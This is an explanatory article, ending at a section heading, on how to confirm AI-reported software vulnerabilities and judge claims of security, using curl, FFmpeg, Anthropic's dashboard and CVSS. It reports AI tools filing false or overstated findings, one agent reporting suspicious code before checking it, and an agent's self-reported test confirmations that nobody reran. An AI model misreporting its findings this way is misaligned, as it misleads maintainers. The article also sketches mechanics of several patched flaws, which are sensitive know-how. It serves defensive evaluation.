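# Confirming AI-Reported Vulnerabilities and Judging Claims That Software Is Secure

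## Why a vulnerability can be shown and its absence cannot

Vulnerability research is the search for flaws in software that an attacker could use. People have long done it by reading code and running automatic tests, and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of it too. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) find in *SoK*, a survey of the published evidence, that AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the results) were already discovering, checking and patching vulnerabilities in real software without human help before the restricted frontier models of 2026. Whoever receives a claim from such a system that a program has a flaw, or that it has none, has to decide whether to believe it.

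Nearly every large video service relies on the FFmpeg library to process video. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, searched FFmpeg with a new model. The search found a flaw in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. A video frame divided into 65,536 slices makes the decoder write outside its memory and crash. Anyone who has the crafted video can confirm the flaw by playing it and watching FFmpeg crash. A run in the same set-up can also end with the statement that no bug exists, but playing a video cannot confirm that statement.

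The frame works because FFmpeg's slice counter can hold larger numbers than the table that records which slice owns each small block of the picture. The table's entries have 16 bits, so they stop at 65,535, and the decoder fills the table beforehand with that value to mean "no owner yet". The counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no lower limit on it. Ordinary video uses only a handful of slices per frame, but if a frame reaches slice number 65,535, that number matches the filler. The decoder then treats a neighbouring block that does not exist as part of the same slice, and writes where it should not.

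A *bug* is any behaviour of a program that its developers did not intend. A *vulnerability* is a bug that lets an attacker do something the program's *threat model* rules out. The threat model is the project's statement of who the attacker is, what they control and what needs protection. The FFmpeg bug dates from 2003, but by Anthropic's account it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. A *proof of concept* (PoC) is an input or script that triggers the reported flaw, in this case the crafted frame. An *exploit* is a PoC developed far enough to give an attacker something useful, such as the ability to run their own code or read secrets. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to turn into an exploit.

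The distinction between a bug and a vulnerability matters a lot in practice. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with scripts to reproduce them, to curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's *maintainers*, the people (often volunteers) responsible for an open-source project, accepted five. They judged 36 to be "just bugs", three not to be bugs at all and one to be flatly wrong.

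### How an AI bug finder works

Anthropic's team puts the program and its source code into a container, a sealed environment without internet access, and starts the model there with a one-paragraph instruction to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that a counter can outgrow the table that stores it. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding debugging code where that helps, and revises or drops the hypothesis if the test doesn't confirm it. It then writes either a report with a PoC and reproduction steps, or a statement that no bug exists.

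The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then run this loop on separate files, starting with the highest-ranked. A final copy checks whether each reported bug is real and interesting, which filters out trivial ones. Humans then *triage* the most severe findings, deciding whether each report is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the maintainer is told privately and the flaw is published only after a fix or a deadline. An acknowledged vulnerability can receive a public identifier called a *CVE*.

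A positive result is convincing because the test has been run and an *oracle*, a mechanism that decides whether the test triggered the flaw, has confirmed it. For C and C++ programs, the usual oracle is a *sanitizer*, code that developers compile into the program to stop it and report an error when it violates *memory safety*, the guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model had found, and all of them were real, which Carlini and colleagues credit to this kind of check. They also say their examples are mostly memory bugs partly because these are easy to check. A faulty permission check may not crash anything, so detecting it requires a different oracle.

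*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also attributes the value of such a pipeline to evidence that a maintainer can act on, rather than to a model's bare judgment that a bug exists. An alarm from the sanitizer means that the program misused memory, but the lack of one means only that the sanitizer detected no misuse on that run, with that input.

### One example against every case

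Let B(x) mean "x breaks the program". A bug report is the claim ∃x B(x), that some x breaks the program. The claim that no bug exists is ∀x ¬B(x), that no x breaks it. Each claim is the negation of the other, so a single crash proves the first and refutes the second, while a million runs without a crash prove neither. In security, x includes input files, every configuration of the program, the libraries and machines it runs on, and whatever an attacker may think of doing.

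Dijkstra (1970) gave the best-known version of this point in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but all of them have to come out right because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. Testers can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. For example, people tested FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated videos, but a flaw involving frames with 65,536 slices remained for sixteen years.

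Taken literally, Dijkstra's remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay about the remark, points out that one can prove a function with finitely many possible inputs correct by trying them all, and that tests always prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. But as the multiplier shows, even a finite set of inputs can be too large to test. Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, he wanted proofs of correctness to depend on the program text alone.

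An AI bug finder reads the code, unlike a black-box tester, so its conclusion that no bug exists may be worth somewhat more than a set of passed tests. It still falls short of what Dijkstra wanted, which was an argument that covers every path through the code and that someone else could check. The bug finder gives only a verdict.

Some evidence also suggests that models scrutinize alarms more than reassurances. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models audited code alongside notes from static analysis (analysis of code without running it), some of which were false. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance of safety in only 28%. Two other DeepSeek models showed the same tendency at lower rates, while qwen-plus showed the opposite, disputing 36% of false alarms and 45% of false assurances. The model can refute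 a false alarm by finding the check that makes the code safe, but to refute a false assurance it has to establish that no such check exists. When asked directly, the model could refute most of the false assurances, so the gap seems to come mainly from what it checks without being asked.

A *clean report* is an audit result that no vulnerabilities, or no further ones, were found. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes an analysis of curl made with Anthropic's model. The analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and also included the line "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found." The curl security team checked the five within hours and upheld one. The team had no comparable way to check that there were zero memory-safety vulnerabilities, and Stenberg expected more flaws to be found.

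On 24 August he posted that Mythos could find nothing more and that a rival tool from OpenAI showed an empty list. Within days the security company AISLE had sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). This is AISLE's own account, though curl's maintainers decided which reports counted. All six vulnerabilities were of low severity. One was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The findings don't prove the May statement false, since curl's code kept changing between May and August. The August results weren't false as accounts of a search either, because a tool can truthfully report that it finds nothing more in a program that still has six vulnerabilities.

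The same asymmetry affects measurement. Reviewers can calculate a finder's *true-positive rate* from its findings alone. This is the share of reviewed findings that they judge real, which statisticians call precision. Calculating its *recall*, the share of the vulnerabilities present that it reports, requires the total number of vulnerabilities, which nobody knows for real software. One remedy is to plant known flaws, called *seeded vulnerabilities*, in the code and count how many the finder reports.

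### Herley's argument about security

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) extends this asymmetry from programs to security in general. Herley assumes only that people can recognise a bad outcome, such as a hijacked account, when it happens, and he defines a secure system as one that will never suffer a bad outcome. A break-in then shows that a system is insecure, but a period without break-ins doesn't show that it is secure, because the prediction that someone will break in has no deadline and so can't be refuted by waiting. For example, Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't establish that the password is secure.

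Herley's corollary is that no observation can show a countermeasure to be unnecessary. A countermeasure is necessary if every secure system has it, so refuting a claim of necessity would take a secure system that lacks the countermeasure. But nobody can observe that a system is secure. New attacks therefore add countermeasures to the list, and no observation can justify removing them, so the list only grows. In an interview with IEEE, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he gave the example of the rule that a password needs eight characters, including upper-case, lower-case and special ones. He said that much of the standard advice on passwords was wrong and that it took decades to find out.

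Another AI scan is a countermeasure of this sort. Ten clean scans do not show that an eleventh would be wasted, and people can always cite an episode like curl's in August as a reason to use another scanner.

Herley tries several definitions of security that might avoid this problem. A project can define security as meeting a list of goals and check whether a system meets them, but an unforeseen attack can still harm a system that meets every goal. A project can also try to prove that bad outcomes are impossible, but any such proof starts from assumptions about attackers. A successful attack will expose a mistaken assumption that attackers *cannot* do something, but no observation will ever reveal a mistaken assumption that they *can*.

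Herley's argument rules out less than the paper's title might suggest. He criticizes claims that a measure is necessary, or that it improves security without any visible difference in outcomes. A claim that a measure suffices against a particular attack can still be refuted, since the attack may succeed, and he does not object to proofs of that kind. He advises stating beforehand what evidence would change one's mind. The claim "no input makes this function write past the end of its buffer" is hardly a forecast about attackers, because its truth depends on the code and on what the programming language means, and we can reason about both.

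### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

No algorithm can do that reasoning and reach the correct answer for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation for any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks.

The proof shows that such an algorithm could be used to build another one that cannot exist. For memory errors, suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it ever writes outside its memory. Given any program A and input i, we could write a new program that first simulates A on i, keeping the simulation within its memory, and then deliberately writes out of bounds. The new program commits the error exactly when A finishes on i, so the checker could be used to determine whether A finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do this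 for all programs and inputs.

People sometimes take the theorem to mean that nobody can verify software. It only excludes one procedure that gives the right answer for every program. A proof about a particular program is untouched, and so is a checker that may answer "don't know", or one that errs on the side of caution and turns away some harmless programs along with the harmful ones. Compilers for statically typed languages already do this: they refuse any program that breaks the typing rules, including some that would have run without trouble. (Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle one could go through all their states. Dijkstra's 10,000 years for a single multiplier give an idea of the cost.)

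People can sometimes prove that a program lacks a precisely defined flaw. They need a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. The result is only as reliable as the *trusted base*, which is everything the proof takes for granted: the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime, and the model of the hardware. The claim "this program is secure" cannot yet be proved this way because it leaves the attackers and harms undefined.

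### What a failed reproduction proves

Running a reported PoC and seeing no crash is just one more test that found nothing, so it isn't enough to dismiss the report. The tester's build may differ from the reporter's, or the flaw may appear only with a rare setting or when two events happen in an unusual order.

Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that a sceptical reader might well have wrongly dismissed because triggering it seems to require an impossible number. The flaw is in the code that tracks which data the other computer has received. An attacker must send a number that is at or below the start of a gap in the received data and also above the highest byte acknowledged so far. OpenBSD compared such numbers by subtracting them as signed 32-bit integers, and a missing check let the attacker pick a number about 2<sup>31</sup>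 away from the real range. At that distance the subtraction overflows, both comparisons come out true, and the machine crashes. A tester who tried only ordinary values would not have found the flaw, however many they tried.

Refuting a report therefore requires a reason why the described behaviour cannot happen or does no harm. Often a check earlier in the code is enough. In the May analysis of curl, the security team struck out three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. Finding such reasons takes expert time, which makes false reports a heavy burden on maintainers. Until someone finds one, a report that nobody can reproduce is unconfirmed, and filing it as false would be a mistake.

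## How to confirm a reported vulnerability

To confirm a vulnerability, a maintainer or a hired security firm runs the reporter's proof of concept against the real software and checks whether an oracle detects the claimed harm. The run may take seconds, but setting it up properly takes longer, and a badly built test can confirm a nonexistent flaw as easily as it can miss a real one.

### The procedure

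The tester first identifies the exact version of the program that the model searched, down to the commit (one recorded state of the source code), because reports go out of date. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models and identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A PoC for one of these flaws may work on the version that the model searched but not on the newest code. The tester tries it on both versions to learn whether the flaw was real and whether it still needs fixing.

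Next the tester builds that version in a clean environment. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system from IBM Research that turns the fixes for old CVEs into search rules, applies the rules to other code and then tries to reproduce what it finds. An AI agent sets up a virtual machine or container, installs what the program needs, compiles it (with sanitizers where they apply) and records the steps. The system then tests one finding at a time, saving the evidence and restoring the environment after each test so that a changed file or a hung process cannot affect the next one.

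The PoC must then use an entry point that an attacker can reach. For example, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists a flaw in the PostgreSQL database that lets a client send the server into endless recursion without logging in, by repeatedly alternating between two kinds of encryption request. A convincing test connects to an ordinary PostgreSQL server over the network and sends those requests. Calling the faulty function directly from a test program would show that it can recurse endlessly, but not that an attacker can trigger the recursion.

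The oracle has to be outside the finder's control. A script that prints "vulnerable" proves nothing, since whoever wrote the script chose the message. The tester should personally compile in the sanitizer, create the accounts or plant the secret, and should also run the program on a harmless input to check that the oracle doesn't report a flaw. Anthropic requires people who report flaws in its own products to validate each finding and supply a working PoC, and it may close theoretical reports written by AI.

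Finally, the tester traces the cause, since a program often crashes in different code from where the mistake is. The dashboard lists a critical flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, as a buffer overflow in a file called `sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc`. That file belongs to the sanitizer, which intercepts calls to standard functions, such as those that copy memory, to check them. The mistake is in the part of FreeRDP that made the call, which the tester finds by following the chain of calls backwards. A PoC can also depend on more than one mistake. One entry for the FreeBSD operating system has two CVEs and names two functions that an attacker combines to gain higher privileges.

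### Reproduced, not reproduced or inconclusive

A finding counts as reproduced when the oracle detects the claimed harm and the cause matches the report. It counts as not reproduced when the setup works and the test reaches the code in question, but the oracle detects nothing. If the program does not build, or the test never reaches the code, the result is inconclusive.

Counting inconclusive results as false alarms can greatly change the share of findings that appear to be real. The IBM system reported 2,933 distinct findings in 14 projects. For 644 of them it obtained evidence from the running program, meaning a crash, a sanitizer report or a sign that the attacker's data had reached a dangerous operation. It rejected 1,099 as not bugs or not exploitable. For 382 it had only an argument from reading the code, and it never ran the remaining 808, of which 704 were in FreeBSD. Wu and colleagues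 treat those 808 as a backlog that more computing time would reduce. The share of real findings is 22% if all 1,190 undecided findings are counted as false and 63% if they are all counted as true.

Evidence from a running program also varies in strength. Only 224 of the 644 findings had a working PoC, and 62 reached the system's highest grade, confirmed as exploitable. The gap was especially wide in FreeBSD, where 459 findings had runtime evidence but only 40 had a working PoC. Anyone reporting a finding as "confirmed" should therefore state what the tester observed.

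### Choosing an oracle for the flaw

Sanitizers work well for memory errors because the rule they enforce is the same in every program. Other flaws break rules specific to the application. Wu and colleagues point out that a successful command injection, in which an attacker makes the program run commands of their choosing, may look like normal operation. The tester has to set up the test so that a successful attack leaves an unmistakable trace.

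A tester can confirm a data-theft flaw by planting a secret and checking whether the PoC retrieves it. For example, the dashboard lists a flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that lets a visitor without an account read anything in the database. The tester stores a random string in a table that no page displays, runs the PoC as an anonymous visitor and looks for the string in the output. If the string contains 128 random bits, the chance of guessing it is one in 2<sup>128</sup>, so finding it practically proves that the data leaked. The tester should choose the string after receiving the PoC, so that the reporter cannot have written it into the script.

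The same idea works in reverse for flaws that let an attacker run commands or write files. The tester picks a random filename, and the PoC must create a file with that name somewhere the attacker should not be able to write. For example, one dashboard entry describes a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, that could let a malicious container image write to the machine outside the container. The tester can check that machine for the new file.

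Testing a reported access control flaw requires two accounts. In Gitea, a service for hosting source code, a key meant for one repository (a project's store of code) could be used to extract data from another. To confirm this, the tester creates two private repositories and gives the attacker account a key to the first. The tester then checks that an ordinary request for a file in the second repository fails with that key, before running the proof of concept against the same file. Without this check, the second repository may be open to everyone, and reading the file would not confirm the flaw.

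To confirm a cryptographic flaw, the tester asks for a forgery. The dashboard includes a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that made it accept a forged signature on any message. This kind of signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. To check it, the library calculates a point on a curve from the message and the signer's details, multiplies the point by s and compares a coordinate of the result with r. If s is zero, the product is the same for every message, so a library that fails to rule out zeros will accept the pair (0, 0) as anyone's signature. The tester generates a new key, keeps the private half secret, picks a new message and checks whether an unmodified copy of wolfSSL accepts the forged pair. The tester checks a certificate forgery in the same way, by picking a website name for which the PoC must produce a certificate that the library trusts.

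Some flaws have no quick oracle. Another wolfSSL entry concerns ARIA-GCM, a form of encryption that needs a different number, called a nonce, for every message under the same key. When wolfSSL reused a nonce, messages still encrypted and decrypted correctly, so a tester would have to record the nonces across a whole connection and look for repeats. That is easy for someone who already suspects this flaw, but none of the AI systems that Wu and colleagues compared on wolfSSL reported it. Race conditions, where the harm depends on the exact timing of two events, are also hard to confirm, because the tester may have to run the PoC thousands of times and still not hit the right moment.

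Confirming a flaw in a program's logic requires knowing what the program should have done. *PoCo* (Andersson, Hobbelhagen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money. One contract's documentation sets the fee for a certain loan at 0.0025 ether, but the code charges 25 wei, a hundred trillion times less. The wrong fee doesn't cause a crash, so the PoC takes out a loan and compares the fee charged with the documented one. The documentation serves as the oracle, and if it were out of date, the same PoC would "confirm" a flaw in a contract that worked as intended.

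### How a confirmation goes wrong

A PoC used to be a sign that somebody had put in work. Stenberg writes that AI-assisted reports to curl now often include good PoCs, and that producing one takes just a prompt or two. This helps maintainers, but it also means they will see more PoCs that run but don't show what the report claims.

The PoC may not run the product at all. One reporter told the curl team that curl's cookie handling overflowed a buffer, but the attached PoC never used libcurl, the library that does curl's work. The reporter withdrew the claim when the team pointed this out. A PoC that contains its own copy of the suspect code has the same defect, because the sanitizer may report a genuine overflow, but in a program the reporter wrote. The tester can catch this by checking that the chain of calls leading to the crash passes through the official build.

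A test harness, the small program that feeds input to a library, can also cause the crash by misusing the library. Suppose the documentation requires text to end with a zero byte and the harness leaves it out. The library then reads past the end of the text, and the sanitizer correctly reports a memory error, but the bug is in the harness. Such rules may also be unwritten. In gpac, a multimedia project, certain functions never return a null pointer when callers use them as the project intends, so the callers don't check for one. A conventional code analyser that didn't account for this rule issued 4,827 warnings about the missing checks. A harness that broke the rule could probably cause crashes at some of those places, although no real caller would trigger them.

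A PoC can also run against the right program without demonstrating the reported flaw. Andersson and colleagues built an AI agent that writes PoCs from auditors' descriptions of flaws in smart contracts. They tested it on 23 real flaws with three different models. It produced 50 PoCs that ran, but only 32 demonstrated the flaw described. The team identified these using the developers' own patches, since a correct PoC should stop working once the patch is in place. They explain that a PoC can reach the vulnerable function without meeting the conditions that trigger the flaw.

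Even a report with a reproducer can be wrong. In November, curl received 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner, and the maintainers judged one of them completely wrong. It flagged correct code, and according to Stenberg, the change it proposed would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Finally, the confirmation may exist only in the AI's own account. Wu and colleagues had their system write patches for 23 findings and then test whether each PoC failed on the patched program and worked again without the patch. All 23 passed, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these results are the agent's transcription of its output and that they did not rerun the tests themselves. Eleven of the 23 findings were in openai-python, OpenAI's Python library, and supposedly had reproducible PoCs. The paper's table of scanned projects lists 34 findings for openai-python and runtime evidence for none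 of them. The two figures may come from different runs, but somebody would have to rerun the eleven PoCs to confirm that they work.

### How often warnings are wrong when nobody runs them

Many AI tools read code and issue warnings without producing a PoC, so someone else has to work out which warnings are real. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, measured how often such warnings are wrong when the tools scan whole projects rather than single functions. They tested five specialised detectors built on language models, two general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code) and four conventional analysers. The tools searched for eight kinds of flaw in 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel. The team reviewed up to 300 warnings per tool and project, 6,442 in all, and classed 5,896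 (92%) as false.

The total combines tools with very different results. The table gives each tool's *false discovery rate*, the share of its sampled warnings that the team judged false. For the specialised detectors, it shows results with GPT-5.4, the newest model the team tried with them.

| Tool | Type | False in C and C++ | False in Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | General agent | 9% | 32% |
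| Claude Code | General agent | 74% | 82% |
| RepoAudit | Specialised AI detector | 95% | not tested |
| KNighter | Specialised AI detector | 96% | not tested |
| IRIS | Specialised AI detector | not tested | 79% |
| INFERROI | Specialised AI detector | not tested | 96% |
| LLMDFA | Specialised AI detector | not tested | 100% |
| CodeQL | Conventional analyser | 86% | 77% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Conventional analyser | 86% | not tested |
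| SpotBugs | Conventional analyser | not tested | 86% |
| Semgrep | Conventional analyser | 100% | 93% |

Codex did far better than the rest, but it issued only 44 warnings, nine of them false. Claude Code issued 131, of which 103 were false. Li and colleagues found that Codex used its tools (for example, to search files or run commands) about 32 times per warning, compared with about 21 for Claude Code. They suggest that Claude Code tended to report suspicious code before fully checking it. Codex also ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the extra checking may not explain the whole difference.

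Codex also judged whether each warning was true, using the project's code, so it may have favoured its own warnings. The team checked 621 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 94%. They drew up to five "true" and five "false" decisions for each tool and project, and Codex never issued more than six warnings on a project, so the check should have covered most of its own warnings. This makes serious favouritism unlikely. However, the verdicts came from inspecting code, not from running PoCs, so "false" here means that a warning was rejected after a careful reading of the code.

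The authors also sorted the false warnings by cause, using categories they developed by examining 355 warnings by hand. In 63% of cases the tool mistook a harmless point in the code for a dangerous one. For example, a detector assumed that a variable named `new` was newly allocated memory, because `new` allocates memory in C++, and warned that it might be empty. In another 15% the tool didn't follow the code from one function into the next. Claude Code reported that a function in Linux returned early without releasing some memory, but the calling function released the memory in that situation. In 9% the tool overlooked a check or a clean-up step that made the code safe.

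These shares depend partly on the method. The authors assigned each warning to the first cause that applied, and they checked first whether the tool had misjudged a point in the code. As a result, a warning with several faults usually went into the largest group. One detector, IRIS running on the older GPT-4, produced 1,640 of the 3,734 warnings in that group. The examples still show why running the program helps. In the Linux case, a tool that tracks memory would have recorded the release that Claude Code missed.

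### From candidates to patches on Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic's own search programme relies much more on tests. Its models look for flaws in open-source software, and six outside security firms that it has engaged try to reproduce a share of the findings. The firms decide whether each one is real and write reports for the maintainers. The dashboard gave these totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
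|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before triage |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that the outside firms examined |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Findings that went to maintainers through the firms' triage |
| Sent directly | 3,225 | Findings without the same independent check, which may include false positives |
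| Disclosed in total | 5,087 | Both routes together, across 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer responded |
| Patched | 629 | Disclosed flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have fixed |

The 94.2% is a true-positive rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and findings that maintainers won't fix as valid. A maintainer may decline to fix a bug because it lies outside the project's threat model or in code that attackers can't normally reach. A valid finding is therefore one that the firm that checked it considers a real bug, but it may not be a vulnerability, and the maintainer may already know about it. By a similar definition, 91% of the reports that curl received from Anthropic's scanner would count as valid, although the maintainers accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities.

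The rate also can't be applied to the other candidates, because the reviewed findings are not a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity. A random sample of this size would put the true rate within about 0.6 percentage points of 94.2%. The firms have not examined the other 31,590 candidates. Maintainers have responded to some of those that Anthropic sent them directly, but the dashboard doesn't show how many they judged real. Depending on how many of the 31,590 are real, between 16% and 99% of the full list is valid. The true figure is probably well above 16%, since the same models produced both groups, but these totals don't show how far above.

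The share of reviewed findings that were valid has risen since 22 May, when Anthropic reported 1,726 valid findings out of 1,900 reviewed, or 90.8%. Subtracting those figures from the November ones gives a rate of about 96% for the findings reviewed in between. The models may have improved, and Anthropic may also have become better at choosing what to send for review. The comparison is loose because the May figures covered only Mythos Preview, while the November figures include other Claude models.

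Of the disclosed findings, 63% went directly to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. The 94.2% rate doesn't cover these findings. A maintainer's acknowledgement doesn't confirm a finding either, because it only means that the maintainer responded, possibly to reject the finding.

All these numbers come from Anthropic, which has an interest in its models looking good. Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability information, compared an earlier version of the dashboard with the ledger about five months into the project. The dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger also had 247 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, which made Garrity doubt the true-positive rate, then 91.4%. Those entries are weak evidence against the rate, since Anthropic also withdraws entries that repeat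 a known issue or that it has replaced after an edit. The difference in patch counts is harder to explain. Anthropic has since made its own corrections, and in November it lowered three totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another.

Outsiders can check individual findings to some extent. Anthropic publishes a *hash* of each report, a short fingerprint calculated from its details, and releases the details when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint to check that the details haven't changed, and follow the reproduction steps if the report includes them. Most findings have not reached that stage. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives, though a slow one, since patches take a long time to write. As of early November, the programme had led to 629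 patches, each for a problem that a maintainer had thought worth fixing.

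## How to decide whether a real bug is a vulnerability, and how serious it is

In May 2026 a programmer ran AI scanners on curl, and one of them produced a crash that anyone could reproduce. *not a security issue* (2026), the programmer's account of the scan, describes a bug in the option that attaches form fields to a web request. curl processes the fields with a function that calls itself for each one, with no limit on depth. When the scanner ran curl with a 150,000-line configuration file it had written, the sanitizer reported that the program had run out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. The scanner still filed the crash as an ordinary bug. To trigger it, an attacker has to get the victim to run curl with the attacker's configuration file or command line, and curl's maintainers don't count that as an attack.

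A PoC shows what a program does with a particular input. Whether that behavior is a vulnerability depends on who can supply the input and what the project promises to protect, and a crash doesn't show either of these. curl's maintainers therefore decide separately whether a bug is a vulnerability. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains that a maintainer first marks each public report as awaiting assessment. The maintainers then confirm it as a low- or medium-severity vulnerability or mark it "none", meaning it is just a bug. They handle anything more serious in private.

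### Five checks after the crash

Some faulty code never runs where an attacker could reach it. curl's maintainers don't accept vulnerability reports about their test servers, debug builds or experimental features that are off by default. Whether an attacker can reach a flaw in a library may depend on the applications that use it. A function that mishandles text is open to attack over the network if some application passes it text from the network, but safe if every application passes it a constant. In *Narratives Mislead*, a study of how language models rate severity, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave two Claude models three reports about flaws in libraries. Both models marked the attacker's position as undetermined in all three because the reports didn't establish who calls the faulty function.

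The attacker must also control the code's input. The recursion crash fails this check because curl's users write their own command lines and configuration files. An attacker who can get someone to run a prepared curl command could instead get them to run a command that deletes all their files. A draft checklist from curl applied a similar test to memory leaks, where a program fails to release memory. It treated a leak as a security issue if a malicious server could trigger it, and all the more if the server could affect the leak's size and rate, because the server could then control roughly when the application ran out of memory.

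Then the effect has to cross a boundary in the threat model. The maintainers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, distrust data arriving from the network but trust the operating system and the developer's own code. A flaw that lets a network request read a private file therefore crosses a boundary, but a flaw that only the developer's own code can use does not, because that code could read the file anyway. Maintainers can also set a boundary in the documentation. If a function is documented to make text safe to display on a web page and doesn't, developers who relied on the documentation have a vulnerability. A function that throws an error where it is documented to return an empty result has only a bug.

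The fourth check is whether anyone uses the configuration that the attack needs. Stenberg complains that AI models now invent sequences of options that nobody is likely to use, or find misbehaviour that happens every time, so any developer would notice it. A rare configuration usually lowers a vulnerability's severity but doesn't rule it out, and curl's definition of "low" severity includes flaws that need rare options or protocols. curl has more than twenty billion installations, so a flaw in a setting that one in ten thousand of them used would still affect two million.

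Finally, the maintainer compares what the attacker gains from the bug with what the attacker could already do. If a malicious server can do nothing worse than crash curl, the maintainers will probably call the flaw a bug, not a vulnerability, because such a server can already stall a transfer or send endless data, and applications have to cope with crashes anyway.

A flaw that curl's team fixed in autumn 2026 passes all five checks. It is a use-after-free in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers over one connection. A malicious server pauses an upload, sends part of a response and cancels the transfer. curl then frees its record of the transfer but keeps a pointer to it, and data from the server can land in the freed memory and redirect the program to the attacker's code. Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The team still rated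 it high rather than critical, because an attacker can run code only if six conditions are met. For example, the upload must be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker must know the victim's type of processor, and memory must be laid out in a pattern that differs between systems. Most attempts would only crash the program.

### How a severity score is built

Many organisations rate severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3, an assessor chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and each value has a fixed weight set by FIRST, which maintains CVSS.

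| Metric | What the assessor decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
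| User interaction (UI) | Whether a victim has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm reaches something under a different security authority | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

When scope is unchanged, the formula is:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
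- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Score = exploitability + impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place (or 0 if there is no impact)

If the harm extends to resources managed by another authority, the formula uses a steeper impact curve and higher weights for privileges, and multiplies the total by 1.08. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

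An assessor might score the recursion crash as a local attack of low complexity that needs no privileges but does need a victim to run curl. The exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 1.83. If the assessor counts the crash as a high loss of availability, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60, and the score is 5.5, which is medium. Another assessor who considers one failed run of a command-line tool a low loss gets 3.3, which is low. But curl's maintainers don't regard the crash as a vulnerability at all. The formula has no term for the project's threat model, so the five checks have to come before the score.

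The HTTP/2 flaw shows how much a severity score can depend on a single choice. With unchanged scope and every other metric at its most severe value, the score is 9.8 (critical severity) if the assessor rates attack complexity as low, and 8.1 (high severity) if the assessor rates it as high. The assessor has to reduce all the conditions about processors and memory layouts to one of those two ratings.

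### Where assessors disagree

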